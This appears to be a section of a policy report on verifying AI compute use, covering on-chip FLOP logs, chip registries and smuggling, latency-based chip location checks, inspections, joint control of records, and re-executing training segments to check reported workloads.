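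A verifier can get the total for a finished model from the log that comes with its final weights, without contacting each chip. This works even if some chips failed during training, because the logs of the other chips still contain the failed chips' last relevant counts.

Petrie and Aarne mention one possible exception, where a chip does work for messages that it never sends. For example, a chip might be used to generate examples of reasoning, produce no useful ones and send nothing. The developer may regard that work as part of the training effort, but it won't appear in the model's log.

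The log can also include too much. If an accelerator answers chatbot requests for a month and then joins a training run, it adds the whole month's operations to the log unless the operator restarts it first. The total is therefore an upper limit on the operations that could have contributed to the run. It is closer to the broad accounting rule of Casper and colleagues than to the narrower rule of Erben and colleagues, which would leave out abandoned experiments.

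Old entries can't establish how much the whole cluster has been used by now. If a third accelerator, C, does 10,000 FLOP on a separate job and never sends anything to A or B, their logs still add up to 3,500 FLOP. That is the right total for the model A and B are training, but the cluster has done 13,500. A and B could exchange messages indefinitely without recording C's work. The verifier would need a recent count from every chip on an independent list, with an allowance for what each chip could have done since its count. Gossip could deliver the counts, but it couldn't show that the owner had connected every chip.

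### How large the log becomes

Each accelerator's entry needs 16 bytes for the session identity and 12 for the count, plus one bit for the source type. A million entries take up about 28 MB, which Petrie and Aarne round to 30 MB. For the 20,000 accelerators in the example cluster, the log is only 0.56 MB.

They consider 30 MB insignificant because accelerators typically send each other gigabytes. That is fair for large transfers, but the rule attaches the whole log to every transfer, including small ones. *Delta State Replicated Data Types* (2016) identifies this as the main weakness of spreading records by sending their full state, and proposes sending only recent changes. Petrie and Aarne instead suggest that some machines could combine the counts for a group of chips. The groups would have to be set up carefully, because a chip that also sent its own count by another route could be counted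 twice.

Restarts make the log longer because each one creates new sessions. Meta's Llama 3 run had 466 interruptions on about 16,000 chips. If the operator had restarted the whole cluster each time, the log would have reached about 7.6 million entries, or roughly 210 MB. That is a worst case, because an operator can usually replace one faulty machine without restarting the rest.

### Data that leaves before the count is final

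An accelerator may still be calculating while it sends a long stream of results. The log at the start of the stream then omits operations that influence the end of it. Petrie and Aarne propose adding an allowance to the sender's count. If accelerator A has done 2,000 FLOP and is expected to do up to 100 more during the transmission, its log records 2,100. If A reaches 2,100 before the transmission ends, the interlock stops the stream. The interlock also holds back incoming data until the stream has finished, so that new data can't affect the results being sent.

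These allowances don't accumulate over time. If A later reaches 2,500 and sends another stream with the same allowance, the total in its log will be 2,600. The receiver replaces 2,100 with 2,600, so the error is still at most 100. An allowance of one second at full speed for every chip in the example cluster would overstate the total by no more than 2 × 10^19 FLOP.

### Computing hidden in outside data

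Restarting a chip sets its counter to zero, so an owner could cheat by training a model up to the limit, saving it to an ordinary disk, restarting every chip and loading the half-trained model as though it were training text. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering". In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) list it among the open problems, though they think it is likely solvable.

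An honest owner also has to save and reload models, for instance after a power failure. The interlocks can therefore attach a signed certificate containing the detailed log to any data that leaves the cluster, and the owner can present it when the data returns. The certificate could instead reveal less, for example only that a model took under 10^26 FLOP. But if two models' certificates give only totals, nobody can tell how much work the models share, so adding the totals may count the shared work twice.

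Data without a certificate gets its own entry in the log, with its size and a 32-byte hash. Petrie and Aarne offer two ways to handle such data.

Auditors could inspect the data and sign a statement that people, not a model, produced it. The verifier checks that the hash in their statement matches the one in the log. The auditors might examine random samples and trace their sources. Sampling could work fairly well against crude smuggling. In the earlier example, the model has 400 billion parameters and 26 trillion training tokens. At two bytes per parameter and four per token, the half-trained model would take up 0.8 TB, hidden in about 104 TB of text. There is about a 98% chance that at least one of 500 random samples would come from the hidden model.

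A cheater could have an earlier model write ordinary-looking text and train the next model on it, and the auditors would still have to recognise that text. Some honest developers also train on model-written text, as DeepSeek did when it used R1 to improve V3, so a rule that accepted only human writing would obstruct normal work. Model-written text would instead need a certificate from the chips that generated it, which a developer can't supply if it bought the text from a company without flexHEG hardware.

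The other approach is to make laundering slow. The interlock would accept outside data only if its hash had existed for some minimum time. An auditor could confirm the hash's age, or the owner could prove it by having posted the hash on a public blockchain. Petrie and Aarne write that if chips stopped at 10^26 FLOP and the delay were three months, reaching 10^27 FLOP would take ten restarts and at least 30 months.

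That is slightly off. Reaching 10^27 FLOP takes ten runs of 10^26, with nine restarts, not ten, so the delays add up to 27 months. The example cluster also needs 145 days for each run at 40% utilisation, which brings the total to a little over six years. A cluster ten times as large would need about 32 months in total.

The calculation also covers only runs that follow one another. An owner with enough chips could do ten runs at the same time, wait three months once, and then combine the results. Models trained separately for so long would probably combine poorly, so much of the computing might be wasted. If parallel runs had to work together more closely, Petrie and Aarne think a delay of even a few seconds could be a serious obstacle. The interlock could impose this delay itself if it had enough memory to hold the incoming data.

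Small amounts of outside data, such as users' questions, could enter without an explanation or a long delay. The log would keep a running total so that an owner couldn't bring in a large model a little at a time.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes FLOP limits built into chips, warns that owners could get around a limit by splitting up a task. It suggests coordinated checks across systems, and possibly central licence servers or limits on cluster size. A central server would bring back the kind of authority that the distributed count was meant to avoid.

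### Public logs and blockchains

Merging records by keeping only the highest count discards evidence of problems. Suppose accelerator A signs a count of 2,500 on Monday and 1,900 on Tuesday, in the same session. Its counter can't go down during a session, so something is wrong. The merged log keeps only the 2,500, so the discrepancy isn't flagged.

An append-only log keeps both records. New entries go at the end, and hashes link them in the same way as a chip's numbered reports. This alone doesn't stop an owner from rewriting the whole log, because, as Abak points out, an attacker can fabricate a complete new chain whose hashes all match. Other people can detect a rewrite if they hold an earlier copy of the log, or at least its latest hash from before the rewrite. If an operator shows one history to a regulator and another to a treaty partner, the two can discover this by comparing hashes.

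A blockchain is an append-only log that many parties store, with a procedure for agreeing on each new entry, so no single operator can quietly replace the history. But agreement takes time, and Shapiro and colleagues describe forcing all operations into one order as a bottleneck. FLOP counts don't need a single order, because their maximum is the same whatever order they arrive in. Order matters more for claims such as who owned a chip first, or whether a hash is three months old.

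Owners could publish only hashes and keep the records private. If every accelerator in the example cluster published one 32-byte hash a day, the hashes would total 640 KB a day. But contradictions like A's two counts would stay hidden until someone opened both records.

Neither kind of log can show that an entry was true when the owner added it. If the meter recorded 40% utilisation when the chips ran at 64%, a blockchain will preserve the wrong figure. Records that nobody entered will be missing from every copy. A public log therefore helps most against an owner that later changes its account, and hardly helps against one that lies consistently from the start.

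### What has been built

The techniques for spreading records are old and widely used. Shapiro and colleagues list file systems such as NFS and Coda, and databases such as Amazon's Dynamo, as systems that copy and merge their state in roughly this way.

The distributed FLOP count exists only as a design. Petrie and Aarne give no measurements of its speed or accuracy, and the interlock and trustworthy meter it needs have not been built. Ansari adds that it is an open engineering question how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic passed through a guarantee processor.

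The counting software would probably take the least work. Petrie and Aarne estimate four person-years for basic automatic checks, which include counting the FLOP behind a result, compared with 10 to 40 for designing the guarantee processor and 2 to 10 for adapting a tamper-evident enclosure. They suggest that work on the checks could begin with mathematical models or software on any platform. A team could therefore test the merging rule on an ordinary cluster now and measure how much traffic the logs add, though the counts would be no more secure than the chips that supplied them.

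## What can serve as the authoritative source?

Copying a record to many machines protects it from loss and undetected alteration, but doesn't make it true. Suppose the owner of the example cluster bought 22,000 accelerators, but the seller's invoice lists 20,000. The owner's inventory, the insurance policy, the regulator's file and a treaty partner's database may all repeat the figure on the invoice. A verifier would then have five matching records, but the four that repeat the invoice would add no independent evidence that its figure is correct.

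Agreement among records is stronger evidence when the records are independent. If five people count the chips separately, and each has a 10% chance of getting the same wrong number, the chance that all five get it is 1 in 100,000. If one person counts and the other four copy the answer, the chance is 10%. A majority vote among records would be worse than useless, because an owner can make as many copies of a record as it likes.

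The verifier needs an authoritative source, which is a record or body independent of the prover that the verifier accepts as settling a claim. Verifying usage reports requires settling which chips exist, which keys belong to genuine chips and who controls the machines, and no single candidate source covers all three.

| Candidate | What it can establish | What it misses | Who might distrust it |
|---|---|---|---|
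| Chip maker | Chips made, their keys and their first buyers | Later owners and users | Rivals of the maker's home country |
| Chip registry | The reported owners and locations of each chip | Transfers that nobody reported | Countries that don't run it |
| Cloud company | Who rented chips, and for how long | The customer's other suppliers, and chips outside the cloud | Regulators, if the company is the developer's partner |
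| Inspectors | Which chips are in a building that day | Other buildings and other days | The host, which may suspect spying |
| Joint body | That enough parties accepted an entry | Whether they were right | A party that the others can outvote |

### What the manufacturer can confirm

All attestation relies on the manufacturer to certify truthfully that a key belongs to a real chip. A dishonest manufacturer could sign a certificate for a chip that doesn't exist, and someone could then put the matching private key on an ordinary computer and have it report that the chip was idle. A Chinese verifier might worry that the US government could order Nvidia to do this, and an American verifier would have the same worry about the Chinese government and Huawei.

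Factory records provide a partial check, because the foundry that makes the chips is often a separate company from the designer. If a foundry processes 1,000 silicon wafers with room for 60 chips on each, and between 70% and 80% of the chips work, the batch contains between 42,000 and 48,000 working chips. A foundry that achieved 80% but reported 70% could leave 6,000 working chips unreported. Auditors would therefore also have to count the rejected chips and watch them being destroyed.

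Sales records are less reliable than factory records because they usually stop at the first buyer. In *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, published by the AI news site Transformer, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described the usual smuggling route. A shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. Some shipments contain a handful of GPUs and others contain 10,000.

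Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is 33 times the example cluster. A manufacturer's list could correctly name the first buyer of every one of those chips without showing that the chips went to China. The wide interval also shows how little anyone knows about where chips are once the paperwork stops being reliable.

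A manufacturer may also have commercial reasons not to look hard for diverted chips. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. Transformer notes that by then prosecutors in Singapore had charged three men with fraud in a case reportedly linked to smuggling. American authorities collected evidence by secretly tracking some AI shipments. Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025) gives about even odds that the technology companies were unaware of the trackers. Hidden trackers are independent of both seller and buyer, but they cover only a few shipments and follow each one only until someone finds the tracker or unpacks the box.

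### A registry from factory to destruction

A chip registry would track chips after the manufacturer's records end. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes one for the United States and its allies that would follow each advanced chip from fabrication to the data centre to destruction. Producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, made a narrower proposal that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) use its existing powers to require a notice whenever someone exports, re-exports or transfers ownership of a controlled chip. The monthly sales reports that BIS introduced in November 2026 provide a small part of this information in five countries.

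If all the entries come from buyers and sellers, however, the registry is just a better organised collection of their claims. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that customs officers compare shipments with the registry and seize undeclared hardware. These checks matter more than making the database tamper-resistant, which the paper also proposes, because opening a crate gives customs officers information that didn't come from the owner.

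The registry also needs a way to tell one chip from another. According to *OHGOOD*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong for a body to coordinate compute governance, most manufacturers already give their AI chips serial numbers. It recommends identifiers that are hard to remove, so that removal would ideally disable the chip or at least leave obvious damage. They should also be hard to forge, since an owner could otherwise show inspectors a fake and use the real chip elsewhere. A number printed on the casing is easy to remove and to forge. A registry could list each chip's public key beside its serial number, and an inspector could then challenge the chip to sign something and check the signature against that key.

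Someone also has to decide which chips to register. *OHGOOD* mentions the H800 and H20, which Nvidia designed to stay within American export limits. A registry with a fixed performance threshold would encourage manufacturers to make chips just below it.

Unlike a chip registry, a workload registry would have data centres list what their chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a simple version, with entries such as "training" or "inference", the project and the size of the job. An operator could probably get false entries into it, for instance by making one large job look like several small ones. Chip identities are easier to check because an inspector can ask to see the physical chip.

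Outsiders can partly check a registry against public information. Epoch AI estimates that its public dataset covered 10–20% of the computing power in the world's GPU clusters in early 2025. Coverage was 43% for Meta, 10% for Amazon's cloud business and zero for Apple, and was particularly poor for Chinese companies. Such a dataset could reveal that a registry had left out a famous data centre, but it would miss most other gaps.

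### Cloud companies as record keepers and verifiers

A registry of chip owners doesn't show who is using the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that some of the largest AI developers mainly rent their computing. The amount they use can therefore be very different from the amount they own. The companies that rent chips to them have to know who they are and how long they used the chips, at least for billing.

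*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies act as intermediaries between developers and governments. The paper compares this role to that of banks, which must identify customers and keep records to prevent money laundering, and airlines, which must check passengers' identities. Cloud companies would keep records of computing use, verify some of their customers' claims, protect models against theft, and in some cases cut off customers who break the rules.

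Heim and colleagues think cloud companies can probably use information they already have to work out the type of workload and the amount of computing it used, without reading the customer's code or data. Confirming which data went into training, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, would require direct access or further development of confidential computing.

Billing records alone give an upper limit. Renting all 20,000 chips in the example for 90 days comes to

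20,000 × 90 × 24 = 43.2 million chip-hours.

Each chip-hour allows at most 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP, so the bill is consistent with any total up to 1.56 × 10^26. The cloud company can't tell from the bill whether the chips ran at 40% utilisation or at 70%, which would take the customer past 10^26. It would need power or performance data to tell the difference.

Customers can also divide their work between suppliers. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which each cloud company adds up a customer's chip-hours and raises a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold. At full speed, 10^26 FLOP takes 27.8 million chip-hours, so a warning at half the threshold would come at 13.9 million. If the customer spread its 43.2 million chip-hours evenly over four companies, each would record 10.8 million and none would raise a warning. The training would probably run more slowly because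 the clusters have to exchange data over longer distances, but the customer might still accept the delay. To detect the split, the companies would have to pool their records and recognise that four different names belonged to the same customer.

Many leading developers either run their own data centres or have close partnerships with a cloud company. Heim and colleagues would apply the duties to internal use too, so that a developer couldn't avoid them by supplying itself. But a developer that supplies itself would still be checking itself, so a regulator would need an outside auditor.

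Governments have done little in this direction since. Heim and colleagues' case study was President Biden's executive order, which his successor revoked. The remote access rule of November 2026 doesn't require data centres to report or verify customers' total computing. In April 2026, Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the UK all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

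### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can help prove its location without GPS, whose signals don't get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. In the method Grunewald describes, a trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends a signal to the chip. The chip signs its reply, and the server measures how long the exchange took.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so

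maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2.

A round trip of 10 ms means the chip is at most about 1,000 km from the server. It may be much closer, because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delays and the chip takes time to sign.

Suppose a chip is licensed for Singapore. The nearest part of China is the island of Hainan, roughly 2,000 km away, and a signal through fibre would need at least 20 ms for the round trip. If the chip answers a landmark in Singapore within 5 ms, it must be within 500 km, which rules out China but not Malaysia or Indonesia. Answers to several landmarks would narrow down the location, because each answer places the chip inside a circle around that landmark, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

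An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its answer, but can't easily make it seem closer. Radio links could make it seem slightly closer, because radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond. A cautious verifier would assume that speed, and would need an answer from the Singapore chip in less than about 13 ms to rule out Hainan. If the answer took longer, the chip could still be in Singapore, but the test couldn't confirm that it wasn't in Hainan.

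According to Transformer, the method is already in commercial use, and a demonstration for AI security purposes worked with Nvidia H100s. Transformer gives no distances or error figures for the demonstration, so the demonstration is better evidence that the chips can take part than that the results are precise. Other research on locating machines from network delays had a median error of under 100 km. That is accurate enough for many countries but not near a border, and half of the estimates were less accurate than the median.

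The cost seems low. IAPS estimates that landmarks near the world's main data centres would require 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The H100 demonstration used servers that Google rents out, so some of the new servers may be unnecessary. IAPS researchers suggest the firmware update could cost less than $1 million.

The main limit is that a chip can respond only while it is running and connected. A chip in a warehouse or a shipping crate can't respond, and neither can one in a data centre with no outside connection. The verifier then has only the chip's last response, which is soon out of date. Another weakness is that if someone extracts a chip's private key and copies it to a computer in Singapore, that computer will respond within the time limit while the chip runs in Shenzhen.

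### The case against location checks

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that tracking every chip in real time isn't feasible at scale. He adds that beacons, GPS parts or "call home" features would be open to attack, and that owners could send location signals through proxy networks, in which another computer answers for the chip. The proxy objection applies to systems that accept a reported internet address. With delay measurements, a proxy in Singapore still has to forward each new challenge to the chip in China and wait for the signature, which takes at least 20 ms by fibre. Delay measurements also need no GPS part or beacon, and occasional checks could be enough. Hoefer is right that a list of sensitive locations would be a target for hackers, however it was produced.

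Location checks can't show who controls a GPU or what it is used for. A GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company's local customers, or it might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The verifier would also need customer records or inspections to distinguish these cases.

Hoefer also argues that honest American companies would bear the costs while smugglers found ways around the system. A smuggler can leave the chips offline, and some honest owners' chips will be offline too. Suppose an exporter has sold a million chips, of which smugglers have 10,000, and 5% of the rest are offline for innocent reasons. About 59,500 chips will fail to respond, and only about one in six of those will be smuggled. But if one buyer bought all 10,000 smuggled chips and none of them ever responds, that buyer will stand out. The checks would be more useful for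 choosing whom to investigate than for proving a violation.

Industry groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association asked Congress in July 2025 for a full feasibility review before any mandate. Others said the bill's original 180-day deadline was unrealistic because major changes to a chip's architecture take two or three years. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, replied that Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary encryption key, according to the company's own documentation. By one IAPS estimate, a rollout could take as little as six months. Nvidia's decision in December 2026 to require tracking software from some foreign customers makes it harder to argue that tracking is impossible, but it is little evidence of how well the software would withstand a hostile owner.

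Nvidia was also worried about losing customers. Transformer reports that after Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, the company said they contained no kill switches or backdoors. If foreign buyers distrust any chip that an American server can locate, some may choose Huawei's instead. Delay checks don't require a kill switch, but buyers have to trust the manufacturer's claim that the firmware does nothing else. Letting buyers' own experts examine the firmware would probably help more than further assurances.

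### Inspectors in the building

An inspector can easily check that a chip is switched off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that chips need racks, cooling and network equipment to operate, so an owner could show that some are out of use by stacking them on a table. Physical inspections need no new technology and could start immediately, but the owner or the host state has to let the inspectors in.

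An inspector comparing a data centre with a registry should check in both directions. Choosing serial numbers from the registry and asking to see those chips can reveal that some are missing, while choosing chips in the building and looking them up can reveal some that nobody registered. An inspector who did only the first check would pass a building that held 20,000 registered chips and 5,000 unregistered ones.

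Owners could also move the same chips between sites ahead of the inspectors. Inspectors could prevent this by visiting both sites on the same day, or by using seals or cameras. Between visits, the count goes out of date like any other report.

The host may suspect that foreign inspectors are spying, and the verifier may suspect that its inspectors were shown a staged scene. Inspectors from both sides could count the chips together and sign the same result. Because they would be independent witnesses to the same chips, their count would be much stronger evidence than two copies of the owner's inventory.

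### Joint control of the record

Any party that can change the registry on its own can also falsify it. One way to divide that power is a k-of-n rule, under which n parties each hold a signing key and a change is valid only if at least k of them sign it. It then takes k parties to add a false entry and n − k + 1 to block a true one.

| Rule | Parties needed to push through a false entry | Parties needed to block a true entry |
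|---|---|---|
| 1-of-2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2-of-2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 |

Requiring any two of the United States, China and a neutral third party to approve each entry looks like the best compromise, since no party can falsify or block an entry alone. But if the third party favours one country, the two of them can outvote the other country every time.

Adding members doesn't solve this if they belong to blocs. Suppose each side has three votes out of seven and one member is neutral. Under a 5-of-7 rule, a bloc can't force an entry through even if it persuades the neutral member, because together they have only four votes. But this also means that either bloc can stop any entry by refusing to sign. Any rule that protects both rivals from being outvoted gives each of them a veto.

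The rules therefore have to specify what happens when a party blocks a change. If the old entry stayed in force, a party could preserve a convenient but outdated record by refusing to sign. It would be safer to mark the entry as disputed, show both versions and send inspectors.

Joint control of the registry protects the record, but an owner can still move the chips without anyone's signature. Unanimous approval also doesn't show that an entry is correct. If all seven parties relied on the same invoice when they signed, that invoice is the only evidence for the entry.

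### The registry in Plan A

The most detailed recent attempt to combine these sources is Plan A, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040.

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's writing but isn't a co-author, describes its hardware rules in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a reply to critics of the surveillance involved. Chip factories, chip buyers and the data centres that host the chips would all have to register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI would enter basic information, such as the size of their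 training runs, in a public database, and would have to be able to prove that they were running the code they claimed.

The public database would contain claims, and the inspections and proofs would make them believable. Publishing the size of each run would still be useful, because rivals, former employees and customers could notice figures that looked wrong, and someone would notice if the developer later gave another government different figures.

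Chips already in use are harder to register than new ones. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), most are in data centres too large to hide, and the two governments would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. They would then move the chips to licensed data centres called "whitesites", and each side could send auditors to inspect the other's sites. Auditors in the factories would make sure that new chips went to whitesites too. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two sides could find 98.5% of existing chips.

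That figure is high given how badly customer records have failed to track smuggled chips. The plan has an advantage over today's export controls because China would help search for chips on its own territory. But China would also have the most reason to leave some of those chips out, as the United States would with its own.

A hidden 1.5% would amount to 150,000 of every ten million chips. At 40% utilisation, 150,000 chips of the kind in the example could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 19 days. Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a country using its hidden chips for military AI would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That many hidden chips may be tolerable under an agreement about superintelligence, but not under one that forbids every undeclared run above 10^26 FLOP.

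Plan A would also extend joint control from the records to the chips themselves. The chips would eventually have cryptographic software that let either the United States or China halt their work at any time, so running them would need the continuing consent of both, a 2-of-2 rule. This would give the registry a means of enforcement, but it would also let each country stop the other's data centres.

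### When the authoritative record goes out of date

A registry that is correct on its first day can be wrong within a month. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would give parties 120 days to register their chips and would require 14 days' notice of transfers. In 120 days, the example cluster could do 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, so its owner could complete most of a 10^26 FLOP run before registering any of its chips.

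The draft treaty counts broken chips as working until someone certifies their destruction. This guards against an owner claiming that 1,300 chips failed on the first day and then using them in secret. The owner has to keep the scrap for inspection, which is inconvenient but easier than proving that a missing chip was broken.

Repairs can also create registry errors without a change of owner. If a technician replaces a faulty board that carries an accelerator, the server keeps its serial number but now contains a different chip with a different key. A registry that lists only servers would not show the change. The repair company should report both keys, and the manufacturer can confirm that it received the old board and sent the new one. That confirmation is useful because it comes from someone other than the owner.

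When chips are stolen, the registry should mark their keys as suspect from the last date someone confirmed the chips' location, which may be weeks before the owner noticed the theft. It should keep the entries, because if one of those keys is later used to answer a location check, the verifier has a lead on the thief, or on an owner who falsely reported a theft.

Corrections should leave the old entry visible and give two dates: when the change happened and when the registry was told. Suppose an owner sells 2,000 chips on 1 August and reports the sale on 15 August. A verifier who attributed the chips' work to the old owner on 10 August made a reasonable mistake, and the two dates show that the sale had not yet been reported. If the registry overwrote the owner's name, nobody could later tell an honest delay from a false statement. The verifier must also recheck any conclusion that relied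 on the old entry, because reassigning two weeks of work to the buyer could put the buyer above a threshold.

All of these corrections depend on continued reporting and inspection. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* notes that Plan A's own authors see about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. If the auditors left, the registry would still show where the chips were on the last day of inspections, but each later sale, repair or move would make it less reliable.

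## How can a reported workload be checked against what the chips did?

A registry can show which chips an owner has, but not whether the jobs in the owner's report ran on them. A verifier can check this by running part of a job again, which is called re-execution. Training and inference are calculations, so repeating one with the same code, data and starting weights should give almost the same numbers.

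For a training run on the example cluster, re-execution would have five steps:

1. During the run, the owner regularly saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint. It hashes each checkpoint, along with the code, data and settings for the next stretch of training, and sends the hashes to the verifier straight away.
2. Later, the verifier picks some of these stretches, or segments, at random.
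3. For each chosen segment, the owner supplies the starting checkpoint, code and data. The verifier confirms that they match the hashes.
4. A cluster that both sides trust runs the segments again.
5. The verifier compares each result with the checkpoint that the owner saved at the end of that segment.

Each segment has to start from the checkpoint where the previous one ended, so the owner can't assemble a plausible record from pieces of different runs.

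### From proof-of-learning to treaty verification

The procedure comes from research on stolen models. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a way for a developer to prove that it had trained a model rather than copied it. The developer keeps checkpoints and a record of the data used between them, and a judge repeats some of the steps. The judge chooses the steps where the weights changed most, because a forger who has only the finished model must include a large change somewhere in the fake record to reach the final weights.

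Repeating a training run never gives exactly the same weights, so the verifier has to allow for some difference. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, used this allowance to forge training records. They searched for artificial training data that would lead from one invented checkpoint to the next within the permitted difference.

Shavit adapted the method to government oversight in 2023. A stolen-model dispute starts with a finished model, but a regulator may not know that a model exists. In Shavit's design, chips therefore occasionally store a hash of the weights they are working on. Inspectors read these hashes from a random sample of chips, and the owner has to produce a training record that explains each one. This connects the record to particular chips. Otherwise, an owner could produce a repeatable record on other machines while using the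 reported ones for something else.

More recent designs also cover inference, which often involves millions of small jobs instead of one long one. They are also meant to work without a cluster that both sides trust.

### How many segments to check

Suppose a share p of the segments is false. A randomly chosen segment is genuine with probability 1 − p. If the verifier checks k segments, the chance that all of them are genuine is (1 − p)^k, so

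chance of finding at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If 1% of the segments are false, 300 checks find at least one with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The arithmetic is the same as for an inspector who examines 300 chips when 1% are altered. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives these figures:

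| Segments checked | Chance of finding a false one if 1% are false | The same if 0.1% are false | False share that a clean result rules out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | Above 2.95% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% | Above 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% | Above 0.30% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% | Above 0.10% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% | Above 0.03% |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the size of the cluster, so large violations take few checks to catch. If the owner of the example cluster reports 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP of permitted work but uses 10^25 of it to train a forbidden model, about 16% of the record is false, and 18 checks give a 95% chance of finding some of it. For 10^24 FLOP of forbidden training, the same chance takes about 185 checks.

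Shorter segments take less time to repeat but require more storage. If the owner divides its 90-day run into 10,000 segments of 13 minutes each, 300 of them contain 3% of the computing, and a trusted cluster of 2,000 similar chips would need 27 days to repeat them. With 100,000 segments, the cluster could repeat 300 in less than three days, but the owner would have to store ten times as many checkpoints. For a model with 400 billion parameters, the weights take up 0.8 TB per checkpoint, so storing them would require 80,000 TB instead of 8,000 TB. The training software's own working values would add several times as much.

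The hashes take up very little space by comparison. The owner can combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one hash stands for the whole record. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the final hash is its root. To reveal one entry out of a million, the owner shows the entry and 20 hashes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) uses such trees to record the intermediate steps of inference and opens only randomly chosen paths through them. On an image classifier and a language model with 7 billion parameters, producing this evidence took milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full cryptographic proof.

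### When the arithmetic fails

The 95% figure assumes that the owner commits to the whole record before it can learn or predict which segments the verifier will choose.

Random checks can miss a large false job if the segments being sampled contain unequal amounts of computing. Suppose an owner lists 10,000 jobs, and one false job accounts for 10% of all the computing. An inspector who picks 300 jobs at random has only a 3% chance of picking it. The inspector should instead choose jobs in proportion to their reported computing, which gives the large job a 10% chance at each draw.

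A missing record has to count as a failed check. If an owner were allowed to lose 1% of its checkpoints without consequences, it could discard the ones from the segments it falsified and blame disk faults.

Finally, the formula assumes the comparison always detects a false segment and never rejects a genuine one. If it detects only half of the false segments, the chance of catching a false report in the 300-check example falls from 95% to 78%. If it wrongly rejects one genuine segment in a thousand, an honest owner has a 26% chance of failing at least one of the 300 checks. The reliability of re-execution therefore depends largely on why honest runs differ.

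### Why the same work gives different numbers

Computers round fractional numbers, so the order in which they add them affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

Accelerators split long sums among many small circuits and then combine the partial results. The order in which they combine these results depends on the chip model, the software and the number of chips sharing the work. It also depends on how many customers' requests the chip is processing together, which can change from moment to moment.

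The initial differences are tiny, but they can grow. A language model chooses each token by comparing scores, and when two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen. The rest of the reply then continues from a different token. In a mixture-of-experts model, rounding can also send a token to a different part of the model. Small differences can build up in training too, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. This is one reason to keep segments short.

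A dishonest owner could exploit any allowance for these differences. It could serve a version of the declared model that needs less computation and blame the changed replies on rounding. It could also send secret data out of the building by encoding it in the choice among several replies that would all pass the check.

### Exact replay and statistical tests

Cankaya proposes removing the uncertainty by having the owner record everything that affects rounding: the chip model, the exact weights, how the owner divided the AI model among chips, the software versions, and the number of requests processed together at each step. Only the last item, a single whole number, changes during inference. The owner would also have to avoid operations whose order depends on which circuit finishes first.

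With this information, the verifier can repeat the additions in their original order. It can run the software directly if it has the same model of chip, or emulate the chip on a different kind of processor. Cankaya demonstrated such an emulator with Qwen3 4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters. The demonstration supports the claim that rounding differences are predictable. It gives little idea of how much computation replaying a frontier model would take, because Qwen3 4B is about a hundredth the size of the model in the example and Cankaya did not try to make the emulator fast.

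Verde, another system that Cankaya describes, fixes the order of operations and uses 32-bit numbers. It produced identical results from language models on several types of Nvidia GPU. This is simpler for the verifier, but the owner has to run the model differently, and 32-bit arithmetic is slower than the 8- and 16-bit arithmetic that large models normally use.

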